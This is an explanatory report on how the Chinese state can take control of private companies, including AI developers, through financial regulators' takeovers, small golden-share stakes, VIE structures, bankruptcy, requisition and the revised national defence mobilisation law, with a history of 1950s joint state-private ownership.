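# Chinese state takeovers and special management shares in private firms

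## Private companies, the state and the Communist Party in China

The Chinese state can gain control of a private company without buying it. A financial regulator may take over the management, a team of officials may move in to supervise the debts, a court may transfer the business to new owners, or investigators may detain the founder. State investors have also bought stakes of about 1 percent in some internet companies, with much greater rights than a stake that size normally carries. These practices matter for AI because private firms do much of the country's technical work. By 2025 China had more than 58 million private enterprises, according to *What's been fueling China's private sector since 2025?* (2026) by the state broadcaster CGTN. They made up over 90 percent of all businesses and about the same share of firms with official high-tech status. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen family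 of AI models, is a private company in this sense. How far Beijing could direct such a company depends on what "private" means in a country where the Communist Party has authority over the government, the courts and the regulators.

### How the party-state is organised

The Party and government in China form a single system of authority, the party-state, in which the Party makes decisions and the government carries them out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), the two hierarchies interlock from Beijing down to small towns. The Party leader outranks the government counterpart at every level, so a provincial Party secretary ranks above the governor and a city's Party secretary ranks above the mayor. The seven men of the Politburo Standing Committee are at the top and also hold the chief posts of state. One of them is the premier, who runs the State Council,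 or cabinet, which includes 21 ministries, three commissions of ministerial rank, the central bank and the audit office.

Companies deal mostly with ministries and regulators, but the Party has set its own commissions above several of these. CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), a translation from Georgetown University, sets out a March 2023 reorganisation in which the Party created a Central Financial Commission and a Central Science and Technology Commission. The science commission decides on national research tasks and coordinates military with civilian technology, and the Ministry of Science and Technology now serves as its executive body. The State Council lost its own commission for financial stability, and the Party took over the duties of that commission's office. The plan also gave a new Party department the job of guiding "Party building" in private firms.

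Formally, these commissions set policy direction and leave other bodies to carry it out. When the Politburo reviewed rules for them in June 2025, it told them to avoid taking over other bodies' functions (Xinhua, *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations*, 2025), presumably because some had been doing so.

The Party also oversees the Supreme People's Court, the prosecutors and the police through a commission for political and legal affairs, so a court that restructures a bankrupt company is also under Party authority. The Party's discipline commission investigates Party members. Its head's top deputy runs the National Commission of Supervision, a nominally governmental agency that can detain people outside the ordinary criminal process.

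China's insurance regulator has changed names twice, so older cases may refer to it differently. The government set up the China Insurance Regulatory Commission (CIRC) in 1998 (SOAS China Institute, *The history of China's Financial Regulatory Reform after 1978*, 2023). In 2018 it merged with the banking regulator to form the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC). The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA) replaced CBIRC on 18 May 2023 (Clifford Chance, *China Establishes New Financial Regulator*, 2023). NFRA covers the whole financial industry except securities (Caixin, *China Inaugurates New National Financial Regulator*, 2023). The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) regulates securities and approves stock listings. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which the Party leads, is the most important regulator for internet companies and public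 AI services.

The central agency SASAC manages state assets for Beijing, but provincial and city governments control far more companies than it does, according to *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Local governments also invest. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, describes public money reaching technology firms through national funds, local investment vehicles, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital that the data provider Zerone tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021. This share covers only private equity and excludes, for example, what a company like Alibaba spends on AI from its own revenue.

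In an experiment summarised by CSIS, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu surveyed Chinese firms in 2019 about which investors they preferred. On average, the firms disliked funds with government ties, especially ties to the central government. The researchers found no significant dislike of funds tied to local governments below the provincial level, perhaps because firms expect city governments to care more about business and less about politics.

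### Four meanings of control

When people say the Chinese state "controls" a company, they may mean that it owns the shares, manages the business, chooses its leaders, or gives orders the company cannot safely refuse. Any one of these can exist without the others, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish them.

Ownership is the easiest to measure, but even this count depends on the definition. VoxEU's *Advance of private sector among China's largest companies under Xi Jinping* classifies a company as state-owned if the state has a majority and as mixed-ownership if the state has between 10 and 50 percent. A firm in which the state holds 1 percent therefore counts as private, whatever rights come with that stake. CSIS compares several counts. For 2017, the narrowest official definition, wholly state-owned firms, gives 133,223 companies, while a threshold of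 30 percent state ownership, which Franklin Allen and his co-authors applied to registration records, gives 628,554. Chang-Tai Hsieh and his colleagues traced chains of joint ventures and found some 3.6 million firms with a link to the state in 2019. Of the 1,000 largest private owners, 78 percent had such a link. But a link may mean only that a family firm shares a factory with a state company, or with another private investor who does, and CSIS rightly warns that it does not amount to direct control.

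Even a majority stake does not guarantee the state control of a company. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the state has less control over its own enterprises, and more control over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. State companies paid the state little or nothing in dividends, and it often failed to carry through major decisions at these companies.

Controlling a company's management is separate from owning its shares. Whoever controls the management decides which bills the company pays and which assets it sells. A regulator that takes over an insurer gains this control by statute for a fixed period, but the shares do not change hands. The original owner may therefore still own the company on paper but have no say in how it is run.

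Within the state, the Party usually exercises control by choosing officials. Its Organization Department recruits and trains them and assigns them to posts. Shortly before the regulator NFRA opened, the department announced who would be its Party secretary (Zou, 2023). Private companies normally choose their own executives, but the state can still influence them through a director's seat attached to a small share and through a Party organisation inside the company.

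Business leaders also enter politics. Milhaupt and Zheng looked up the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private firms and found that 95 were current or former members of bodies such as the people's congresses, the official legislatures, as were eight of those at the ten largest internet companies. These seats carry little power, so they are weak evidence that their holders were taking instructions. Milhaupt and Zheng interpret them mainly as a signal of allegiance that helps in dealing with banks and regulators and protects against local officials who want a share of a lucrative business.

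The state also controls firms through orders, which are the hardest kind of control to document because they need no legal basis. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the main economic planning agency, had legal power over only a small number of prices. A 2001 catalogue listed 13 categories, including electricity and postal services. The NDRC had no such power over cooking oil, but when producers raised prices or prepared to in 2010, it summoned their executives to three "interviews" and at one of them told them to freeze prices for four months, which they did. Officials often prefer to give even vaguer instructions, known as window guidance, which are informal and usually unpublished.

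An owner who resists a state takeover may still lose control of the company. Milhaupt and Zheng describe how the provincial government of Shandong planned to consolidate its steel industry, with a state-owned steelmaker acquiring the private company Rizhao Steel. Rizhao's owner, Du Shuanghua, objected repeatedly and moved 30 percent of its assets into a company listed in Hong Kong to try to block the deal. The state-owned steelmaker still acquired 67 percent of Rizhao in 2009.

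Milhaupt and Zheng's account of the wider economy suggests why firms give in even when the law is on their side. Companies with political connections found it easier to get bank loans and stock listings, and a firm that defies one agency will sooner or later need something from another. Their evidence is limited to the steel and cooking oil industries more than fifteen years ago, and they say that the government does not have unbridled control over private firms. Still, it establishes that a government order may work even without legal authority or state shares.

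Scholars disagree about who has more power in this relationship. Milhaupt and Zheng treat capture as central, arguing that large firms of every ownership type prosper by aligning themselves with the leadership's goals and receiving favours in return. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai, in *Party-state capitalism in China*, put the Party's political survival ahead of economic development and stress its growing use of power to discipline private capital. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company that has grown large on state favours has more to lose when the state withdraws them. Hsieh, in the CSIS study, describes the state as having "two strong hands", one supportive and one restrictive.

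### The variable interest entity

For China's internet companies there is a prior question, which is what exactly the state would be taking a share in. Chinese law restricts or prohibits foreign ownership in industries such as telecommunications and internet services. A founder who wants foreign capital as well as an internet licence therefore needs more than one company. The web portal Sina pioneered the workaround for its American listing in 2000, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026), and Alibaba and Tencent later used it too. It looks like this:

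```
Foreign and other investors
        |  own shares in
Offshore parent (often in the Cayman Islands)
        |  owns
Subsidiary in China
        |  has contracts with, but no shares in
Chinese licence holder (the VIE)
        |  whose shares belong to
Chinese citizens, often the group's own managers
```

The licence holder at the bottom is called a variable interest entity (VIE), an accounting term for a company that another firm controls by means other than shares. Here the control comes from contracts, which Alibaba (2026) describes in its annual report to American regulators. Its subsidiary lends money to the licence holder's owners. In return, they pledge their shares to the subsidiary as security, sign over their votes, including the power to appoint directors, and grant it options over the licence holder's capital. The licence holder also pays the subsidiary substantially all of its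 profits as a service fee. Accounting rules then allow the Cayman parent to include the licence holder's results in its own, although the parent owns none of the equity.

At Alibaba, the same four individuals hold interests in the licence holders for the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall and for Alibaba Cloud, through layers of companies and partnerships. All four are Chinese citizens from the group's management or partnership. In the year to March 2026, the major licence holders earned RMB 119.6 billion from outside customers, only about 12 percent of group revenue, and paid RMB 21.5 billion in technical service fees to Alibaba's subsidiaries. But the group could not lawfully run those businesses without their licences.

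The variable interest entity (VIE) structure is legally fragile. Alibaba warns investors that no court has tested the contracts. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission add in an *Investor Bulletin* that the Chinese government has never expressly approved such structures and could decide at any time, without notice, that they break the law. When Beijing banned for-profit tutoring in July 2021, it specifically prohibited foreign investment in education companies through VIEs. The state therefore has leverage over every group that uses a VIE, even without owning shares in it.

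The structure also explains why a state investor would want shares in a mainland company rather than in the offshore parent, where a 1 percent stake would carry only a small vote. A 1 percent stake in the licence holder is worth little as an investment, because the fees have already moved the profits elsewhere, but it makes the state a shareholder in the company whose permits keep the service running. If the stake comes with a board seat, its financial size hardly matters.

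Some AI developers are now abandoning the offshore structure. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all have parent companies in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *First Chinese AI startups are reportedly ditching offshore structures*. The AI developer MiniMax went public through a Cayman variable interest entity (VIE), according to Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026). But only 28 of the roughly 470 offshore listings that the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) approved after new filing rules in 2023 used a VIE. The CSRC denies any blanket ban. In March 2026, however, it said it had told some companies with foreign parents to unwind that structure, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*.

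StepFun, a model developer with heavy state backing, converted its main operating company into a domestic joint-stock company that April. Its competitor Moonshot AI faces a harder choice because it raised more than $2.2 billion offshore from investors including Alibaba and Tencent. A lawyer in ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* attributed the pressure to Beijing finding it very difficult to regulate a company in real time when its headquarters are abroad. Moving onshore puts a developer's parent company, as well as its licences, under Chinese law.

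### The instruments

The means by which the party-state has gained control of private firms, or a hold over them, are these:

- Takeover (*jieguan*): a regulator assumes a financial firm's management for a fixed period under statute, without thereby acquiring the shares.
- Working group: officials and advisers enter a company, or sit above it, to run it or supervise its debts, often with no statutory takeover.
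- Bankruptcy reorganisation: a court supervises the restructuring of a company's debts and can transfer it to new owners.
- Detention and exit bans: supervision commissions hold a person without access to a lawyer, a practice called *liuzhi*, or the authorities stop an owner from leaving China.
- Special management share, or golden share: the state buys a small stake, usually about 1 percent, that carries rights such as a board seat or control over content.
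- Party organisation: Party members inside a company form a cell, branch or committee.
- Window guidance and state money: officials tell a company informally what they want, or state funds become investors it depends on.

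## Joint state-private ownership in the 1950s

Between 1949 and 1956 the People's Republic of China absorbed nearly all of its private industry without passing a law to expropriate it. The main method was *gongsi heying*, or joint state-private ownership. The state became a partner in a private firm and took over its management, while the former owner kept a title, a claim to some income, and usually a job. According to plan figures in the CIA's *Industrial Organization and Planning in Communist China*, state enterprises produced 63.8 percent of industrial output in 1956, joint enterprises 31.1 percent, and private businesses 0.4 percent.

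Nishimura's *中国民族資本の保護育成と社会主義的改造*, a Japanese study of the laws on private capital, describes how the new government confiscated the holdings of the "four great families" tied to the defeated Nationalists, all at once and without compensation. Other Chinese owners counted as "national capitalists", whom the Party had promised to protect. Article 31 of the Common Program, the provisional constitution of 1949, provided only for the state to encourage private capital toward "state capitalism", for example by having private firms process goods for state enterprises.

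### State orders and raw materials

Processing contracts did much of the work. The state supplied a factory with raw materials, paid it a fee and took the finished goods. A mill that accepted such a contract still belonged to its owner, but the state was now both its supplier and its customer. So, in *The Policy-Making and Political Economy of the Abolition of Private Ownership*, used Party documents released since the 1980s to trace how fast this spread:

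| Year | Private firms' share of industrial output | Share of private output made for state contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 63.3% | 11.9% |
| 1950 | 51.8% | 28.8% |
| 1951 | 50.1% | 42.7% |
| 1952 | 39.0% | 56.0% |

Private industrial output grew 54 percent from 1949 to 1952. But the state sector grew much faster, and by then more than half of what private factories made went to the state.

Merchants had less protection than manufacturers because the Party regarded trade as unproductive. When the state became the sole buyer of cotton yarn in January 1951, yarn wholesalers lost their business. Officials in Shanghai steered them into making vacuum flasks and dyeing cloth, and the number of yarn wholesalers there fell from 326 to 48 within a year.

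The contracts also gave owners bad incentives. A factory that could pass on its costs had little reason to keep them down, and newspapers of the time reported firms wasting materials and overpaying workers to claim higher fees. Bribery grew too, since an owner's income now depended on the officials who handed out orders. Party leaders blamed the capitalists for this, whereas So blames the contract system.

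### The Five-Anti campaign

In early 1952 the Party launched the Five-Anti campaign against private business. It targeted bribery, tax evasion, theft of state property, cheating on government contracts and misuse of state economic information. A parallel Three-Anti campaign dealt with corrupt and wasteful officials. Both started in the north-east and spread across the country within months.

The campaign did not change who owned most firms, but it ruined many of them financially. Fines were heavy enough to bring down whole trades, including hardware, timber and electrical goods. In Shanghai, private factories' share of factory turnover fell from 78.4 percent in the second half of 1951 to 62 percent in May 1952. State orders made up 81.5 percent of their remaining turnover between March and June.

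Chen Yun, the vice-premier in charge of the economy, tried to repair the damage. He ordered local governments to limit state-run shops to about a quarter of trade and set profit margins of 10 to 30 percent on state contracts. Local officials were slow to comply, and owners were by then too frightened to invest, according to So.

Private owners had lost authority inside their own firms. When Li Weihan, the head of the Party's United Front Work Department, led an investigation of several large cities in spring 1953, he found that workers no longer obeyed management, staff did not dare to manage, and costs were rising. Li had thought that the transformation of private firms should wait until China had industrialised, but the visits changed his mind.

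### From contractor to joint enterprise

Mao Zedong had expected private business to last for about 15 years after the Party's victory. In September 1952 he told colleagues that the transition to socialism had already begun and would take 10 to 15 years. Li's report of May 1953 proposed how to carry it out. It ranked the forms of state capitalism from occasional state purchases, through regular processing contracts, to joint enterprises at the top. In a joint enterprise, the state's delegate would consult the owners' delegate before making the final decision. Owners would receive a guaranteed dividend, capped slightly above the interest on a bank savings account, and anything beyond that would go to the state. The Politburo discussed the report in June 1953, and Mao approved it.

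At this stage owners still received about a quarter of the profits, according to Mao's *On State Capitalism* (1953), with the rest going to taxes, workers' welfare and the expansion of the business. In July 1953 he acknowledged to the Politburo that the new policy had largely weakened the capitalists' rights to own, hire and manage.

The CCP Central Committee's *Suggestions of the Central Finance Commission*, dated 4 March 1954, dealt with converting capitalist enterprises with ten or more employees. On 2 September, the cabinet passed provisional regulations on joint state-private enterprises. These defined a joint enterprise as one in which the state invested and to which it sent officials, and they put the state's side in charge. They also promised to protect private shares and made conversion depend on the state's needs, the firm's suitability and the owner's willingness.

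The state assigned custody of its shares and supervision of the firms to different bodies. Under measures reproduced on the Common Program website, the Bank of Communications kept custody of the public shares, while ministries and local bureaus guided and inspected each firm's business policy and production plans.

### Whole trades in a few weeks

Until 1955 officials mostly converted one company at a time. In the second half of that year large cities began to convert whole trades, turning all the firms in a trade, good or bad, into joint enterprises at once. The Central Committee called in provincial and city Party leaders in November to speed this up. On 10 January 1956 Beijing became the first city to announce that it had converted all its private industry and commerce. Five days later more than 200,000 people celebrated in Tiananmen Square, according to Xinhua (2026), and the mayor declared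 that the capital had entered socialist society. Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangzhou and more than 50 medium-sized cities followed. Mao had expected the conversion to take 10 to 15 years, but it was largely complete in less than four.

The haste caused problems that the government soon had to correct. A directive of 28 July 1956, printed in the *Gazette of the State Council of the People's Republic of China* (1956), required officials to adjust trades in which they had merged too many workshops and stores during the spring. It also required them to find suitable work for everyone who had held a post at a converted firm. Trade associations and former owners could propose who should do which job, but the government department in charge of the trade had to approve the plan. A former owner might stay at his old factory as a salaried deputy manager, at the state's discretion.

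### What the owners were paid

In early 1956 the government replaced the owners' share of profits with fixed interest, which some joint enterprises already paid. The July directive required every joint enterprise in the country to pay its private shareholders 5 percent a year on their assessed capital, whatever its size, trade or region and whether it made a profit or a loss. Firms already paying more could continue, and those paying less had to raise their rate. The first payments, for the first half of 1956, were due that July and August. The state stopped paying after the third quarter of 1966, as the Cultural Revolution began, and the joint enterprises became fully state-owned.

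Take an owner whose factory the appraisers valued at 100,000 yuan:

- Each year he received 5 percent of 100,000, which is 5,000 yuan, or 1,250 a quarter.
- From the start of 1956 to September 1966 there were 43 quarters, so he received 53,750 yuan in all.
- The state never repaid the 100,000 yuan itself.

The owner therefore got back a little over half of the assessed value of 100,000 yuan, spread over almost eleven years. Discounted at 5 percent a year to allow for the delay, the payments were worth about 41,000 yuan at the start of 1956. At that rate, interest paid forever would have been worth the full 100,000 yuan, so the decision to stop paying cost the owner more than half the price.

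The valuation mattered just as much. If a factory was worth 200,000 yuan but appraisers valued it at 100,000, the 5 percent interest was only 2.5 percent of its true value, and the total interest came to about 27 percent. The State Council's February 1956 rules on appraising private firms' property covered machinery, buildings, stock and funds. They did not mention brands or goodwill, so a famous name added nothing to the interest, even though the state kept the name. When descendants of the Shanghai optician Wu Liangcai opened a shop under his name in 2001, the state-owned successor firm objected. A court sided with the firm because the family could not prove that they had withheld the name in the 1950s.

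Owners risked a low appraisal, but joint ownership could also benefit them. The owner of a failing workshop received 5 percent on capital that might otherwise have earned nothing, and he no longer had to cover the workshop's losses. Where a family's home and shop shared a building, the July directive said that only the business premises should go into the joint enterprise, and the family kept the rest.

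Most of the private shareholders were not rich. Chinese histories usually give their number as about 1.14 million and their combined assessed capital as some 2.4 billion yuan, an average of roughly 2,100 yuan each. The state paid the average shareholder about 105 yuan a year, and paid all shareholders together 120 million yuan a year.

According to Nishimura, Chinese jurists argued after 1956 over whether these shareholders still had title to the means of production and how the interest they received related to that title. The government answered in a 1983 document that the assets of the joint enterprises belonged to the state and should not go back to individuals. Former owners and heirs who sued for their shares lost.

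### How far the owners consented

Historians disagree about whether the Party had planned the takeover all along and whether the owners agreed to it, and the two questions are often conflated. Most earlier Western historians thought the Party had planned it and had tolerated private firms in 1949 only temporarily, to get the economy running again. Others attributed the takeover to the Korean War, or to the start of central planning in 1953, which left little room for private firms.

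In So's account there was no hidden plan, and his evidence is good. In July 1949 a regional Party bureau forbade officials in the Henan town of Shangqiu to keep investing in private firms. Some struggling owners asked the state to become their partner, and the government was sometimes unwilling, partly because it lacked money and staff and partly because it feared that other owners would see nationalisation coming. He argues that the leaders really believed private business could grow under a state plan. They took away its markets and then read its decline as proof that socialism worked better.

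Giving up their firms in 1956 was a "rational choice" for owners, according to So, because ownership had by then become an empty shell. That seems right, but it says much less about consent, because the state had made ownership empty. An owner who could not buy cotton or sell cloth without the government, and who had been through the Five-Anti campaign, had little to gain by refusing. Leaving had not been easy even in 1949. According to a history on the Common Program website, owners could follow the Nationalists to Taiwan or go to Hong Kong or further abroad, but most other countries had strict immigration controls.

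Xinhua describes celebrations with gongs, drums and lanterns in early 1956, but Nishimura finds that capitalists' resistance peaked the following year over the buy-out policy and became one of the issues in the Anti-Rightist campaign against the Party's critics. Consent was probably most genuine among owners who had asked for a state partner before 1953, and least genuine in January 1956, when whole trades converted together and the 1954 requirement that owners be willing can hardly have had much effect.

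### What came back and what did not

Some of these methods reappear in the later cases. When a regulator takes over an insurer, officials again run a company whose shares belong to someone else. Firms that depend on the state also still find it hard to refuse its demands, although a modern firm is more likely to need a licence or a loan than an allocation of cotton. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Chinese Government’s Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* (2021) says that the government may compel any company to serve its interests, whatever its formal ownership.

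The state has not revived the conversion of whole trades or the payment of fixed interest. Later interventions target particular companies, and the small stakes the state now takes in internet firms leave most shares with their existing holders.

This history is still sensitive, however. When Xinhua published an article on the 1950s in June 2026, as part of a series on Party history, some readers abroad took it as a sign that joint ownership was about to return. Pekingnology's *Much Ado About Xinhua’s “Joint State-Private Ownership” Article* argues convincingly that the article repeated the standard official history and announced nothing. It instead cites Xi Jinping's assurance to entrepreneurs in February 2025 that basic policy toward private business would not change, and the Private Economy Promotion Law passed that year. These are better evidence of present policy than a history article,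 but they are less reliable as a guide to the long run, because on So's account the leaders also meant their 1949 promises to private business, and they had abandoned them by 1953.

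## The legal power to take over a company

Chinese law lets a regulator take over the management of a private company only if it is a financial firm. Insurers, banks, trust companies and securities firms hold other people's money under licence, and the regulator can replace the people in charge when that money is at risk. To gain control of a software or chip company by law, the state would have to use bankruptcy, emergency requisition or mobilisation for national defence, all of which serve other purposes.

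### Financial firms

| Type of firm | Legal basis | Trigger | Longest takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Insurance Law, Articles 144–148 | Seriously inadequate solvency, or illegal conduct that harms the public interest and seriously endangers solvency, or may do so | 2 years |
| Bank | Commercial Bank Law, Articles 64–68; Banking Supervision Law, Article 38 | An actual or likely credit crisis that seriously affects depositors | 2 years |
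| Trust company | Banking Supervision Law, Article 38 | An actual or likely credit crisis that seriously affects clients | None stated in the article |
| Securities firm | Securities Law, Article 143; State Council regulations of 2008 | Illegal operation or major risk that seriously endangers the market and harms investors | 12 months, plus a possible 12 more |

The financial regulator NFRA decides on takeovers of insurers, banks and trust companies, and the securities regulator CSRC decides on takeovers of securities firms. Neither has to ask a court first. The NFRA also licenses insurers and monitors their solvency, according to Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2025).

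The regulator can intervene in an insurer that is still solvent, meaning that it has enough assets to cover what it has promised to pay. For example, an insurer might break the rules by lending heavily to its owner's other companies but still be able to pay every claim. The regulator may act if the loans harm the public interest and could seriously endanger solvency later. The regulator itself judges whether the loans pose that danger.

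The Insurance Law specifies little about what happens next. Article 145 lets the regulator decide the takeover group's membership and methods, which it must announce. The Commercial Bank Law is a little more specific and gives the takeover body the power to run the bank. The 2008 regulations on securities firms are the most specific. The head of the takeover group assumes the powers of the legal representative, the person who can act in a Chinese company's name, and the shareholders' meeting, the board and the senior managers stop performing their duties.

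Under both the Insurance Law and the Commercial Bank Law, a takeover does not change what the firm owes or is owed, so insurance policies remain valid and creditors can still demand payment.

Shareholders also keep their shares, but the regulator has a separate power to make them sell in some cases. Under Article 151 of the Insurance Law, if a shareholder has used deals with related companies to seriously harm an insurer and endanger its solvency, the regulator can order the shareholder to correct this and restrict the shareholder's rights until it does. If the shareholder refuses, the regulator can order it to sell its shares. Article 37 of the Banking Supervision Law contains a similar power over a bank's controlling shareholders. The regulator can also ask the border authorities to stop responsible directors and managers from leaving the country during a takeover, and ask the courts to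 freeze their property.

A takeover of an insurer ends when the regulator decides that the firm can operate normally again. If the firm is insolvent, Article 148 lets the regulator ask a court to reorganise or liquidate it. A bank takeover can also end early through a merger. The regulator used the full two years allowed at Anbang Insurance, starting in 2018.

### The unfinished financial laws

Most of these provisions date from the 1990s and 2000s, and the legislature is rewriting several of the statutes. A revised Banking Supervision Law reached its second reading in August 2026. The trade-promotion body CCPIT calls it the most extensive overhaul since the law took effect in 2004, although Xinhua's *China seeks to revise banking regulation law to strengthen consumer protection* (2026) describes mostly customer protections. NPC Observer, a website that tracks Chinese legislation, expected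 the revision to pass by early 2027 (*NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026).

A general Financial Law will sit above the sectoral statutes. The first draft had 95 articles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls law to promote high-quality financial development* (2026), and legislators took up a second draft on 2 November. National Business Daily (2026) reported that some respondents to the public consultation asked for stronger measures against failing local institutions. The main changes the legislature's spokesman announced for the second draft concerned other matters, such as online marketing and cross-border finance.

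The Financial Stability Law would matter more to shareholders because the central bank's 2022 draft provided for writing down their equity in a failing institution, which the existing takeover articles do not. The bill had its first reading in December 2022, and parts of it have since moved into the Financial Law. In April 2026 a legislative spokesperson denied that the bill had been dropped, according to Caixin's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026). NPC Observer's *NPC Calendar June 2026* (2026) then forecast a review in June, but the bill was on neither the August nor the November agenda. It appears to have stalled again, which leaves regulators with the older statutes.

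### Bankruptcy reorganisation

Bankruptcy can transfer a company to new owners, whether it is a technology company or a bank. Under the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, in force since 2007, a court can reorganise a company that cannot pay its debts as they fall due and either has too few assets to cover them or plainly lacks the means to pay. The court can also act earlier if the company is clearly likely to lose its ability to pay. The company or a creditor may apply for reorganisation, as may the regulator if the company is a financial institution.

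The court appoints an administrator, who takes control of the company's property, seals and accounts, although the court can let the existing management stay on under supervision. Whoever is in charge has six months to propose a plan, and the court can extend this by three months. Creditors vote on the plan in classes. A class accepts it if a majority of the creditors present vote in favor and those creditors hold at least two-thirds of the class's debt.

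Shareholders vote as a separate group if the restructuring plan would reduce their stakes. But the court can approve the plan over their objection if it finds their treatment fair and the plan meets the law's other conditions. An owner can therefore lose the company without agreeing to sell it. A revision now before the legislature would add a section on negotiations before a formal restructuring, according to Xinhua's *China mulls 2nd draft revision on enterprise bankruptcy law* (2026).

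### Requisition in an emergency

Chinese law distinguishes between requisition (*zhengyong*), in which the state borrows property, and expropriation (*zhengshou*), in which it becomes the owner. Article 245 of the Civil Code permits requisition of land, buildings and movable goods for urgent needs such as disaster relief or epidemic control. The state must return the property after use and pay compensation. Article 243 permits expropriation of land, buildings and other real property in the public interest. Neither article mentions shares in a company.

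The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, gives governments at county level and above a similar power over equipment, facilities, premises and vehicles. The law applies to natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public security. Another amendment, part of a bill covering 15 laws, was on the agenda for November 2026.

Article 17 of the National Intelligence Law lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings when their work requires it, even without an emergency. They must return what they take. An intelligence agency could presumably use this power to occupy part of a company's offices, but that would not give it the right to appoint the management.

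### Mobilisation for national defence

The National Defence Mobilisation Law, which the legislature revised on 28 August 2026, effective from 1 October, grants much broader powers. Mobilisation means turning economic and social strength into military strength. Threats to the country's "development interests" can now justify it, alongside threats to sovereignty, unity, territory and security, according to the new text printed in People's Daily's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026).

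That phrase is new to this statute but has been in the National Defence Law since 2020. Zhang Cong (2026), of the military's National Defence University, interprets it to cover supply chains and energy routes abroad, and says the country now has such interests in AI. A foreign embargo on chips could arguably qualify.

Under the formal procedure, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose a national or partial mobilisation. The legislature's Standing Committee decides on it, and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it at the same time.

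Under the revision, the Standing Committee still votes on the decision, but the vote is unlikely to restrain Xi Jinping, who heads the Party and the Commission and signs the order as president. OSW's *Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from a Polish think tank, overstates the change in the text when it concludes that the revision in effect removes state bodies from the decision and leaves it to the Party and Xi.

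Once mobilisation begins, the state can requisition civilian property. The legislature's April 2026 draft set out the steps:

- The armed forces tell a county or higher government what they need and cannot get from stockpiles in time.
- The government requisitions the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt.
- After use, the government returns the property, restored to its original function if the military has converted it.
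- If the property is lost or beyond repair, or the owner has suffered direct economic loss, the government pays fair compensation.

Under the draft, a company that refused would first receive an order to comply by a deadline. After that, the government could force it to comply and fine it.

The final law added expropriation to this chapter. Expropriation is a compulsory transfer of ownership, as the Taiwanese outlet I-Media notes in *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026). Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* treats the addition as a major extension of the power to seize private property. The step is smaller than it looks because the National Defence Law has allowed expropriation for mobilisation since a 2009 amendment, but the statute that officials would apply now includes it too.

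### What mobilisation would require of AI companies

The revised law does not name artificial intelligence. Article 8 commits the state to developing mobilisation forces in "emerging fields", and Xu Kui, a professor at the National Defence University interviewed by Tong Xinyu (2026), counts AI among them. Li Weihai, a legal scholar in the same interview, says that mobilisation now extends to data and the allocation of computing power.

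The firmest duties fall on companies that carry out military research or production and on their suppliers. Article 47 requires the companies to stockpile the technology, data and software they need for their assigned tasks. Once mobilisation begins, Article 49 requires anyone who supplies them with technology, data or software to put their needs first. An AI developer whose model a weapons maker relied on would have to serve that customer ahead of others. The state compensates the firms that carry out the military tasks for direct economic losses.

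In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman concludes from the April draft that Chinese law treats a model such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as an asset the state can mobilise. She is right that preparation is a peacetime duty, but that duty falls short of giving the state a right to run Moonshot.

Under Article 7 of China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law, the state must set up a data service for mobilisation and collect closely related data "according to law". How much a company must hand over will depend on other rules, and Zhang writes that ministries still need to work out the detailed measures. The data company Datenna therefore goes too far in *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) when it claims that the article removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian companies' data and the military.

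Civilian officials would handle much of this. Thorne (2024) told a US congressional commission that reforms begun in 2022 moved responsibility for administering mobilisation from the military to civilian economic planning authorities. A technology company may therefore receive mobilisation demands from the same officials who approve its projects.

### A solvent technology company

The takeover statutes do not apply to an AI developer that pays its debts and holds no financial licence, even if its founder refuses to cooperate. They would apply to a bank in which a technology group had invested, such as WeBank, whose largest shareholder is Tencent. But if NFRA took over WeBank to protect depositors, it would gain no authority over Tencent's AI models.

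Bankruptcy is also unavailable while the developer can pay its debts. But many AI start-ups lose money and survive on new investment, much of it from state-affiliated funds. If those investors withdrew and the company fell behind on payments, a creditor could ask a court to reorganise it. The process could take most of a year, though, and researchers could leave in the meantime.

Requisition would give the state a company's physical property rather than the company itself. Officials could take the developer's servers in a qualifying emergency, and the servers might contain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. It is unclear whether the state could lawfully copy the weights and keep them after returning the servers. The April draft of the mobilisation law defined the civilian resources open to requisition as facilities, equipment, premises and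 other materials. It named software and data only in the separate articles on stockpiling and supply, which suggests that they were not meant to be requisitioned.

The best legal basis for a takeover is the mobilisation law's chapter on "special measures". The April draft allowed the State Council and the Central Military Commission to impose controls on whole industries, including telecommunications and information networks, and to introduce special working arrangements inside companies. It also allowed any other necessary special measures. According to Datenna, the final version requires such measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely. That wording could probably still cover the temporary management of an AI developer.

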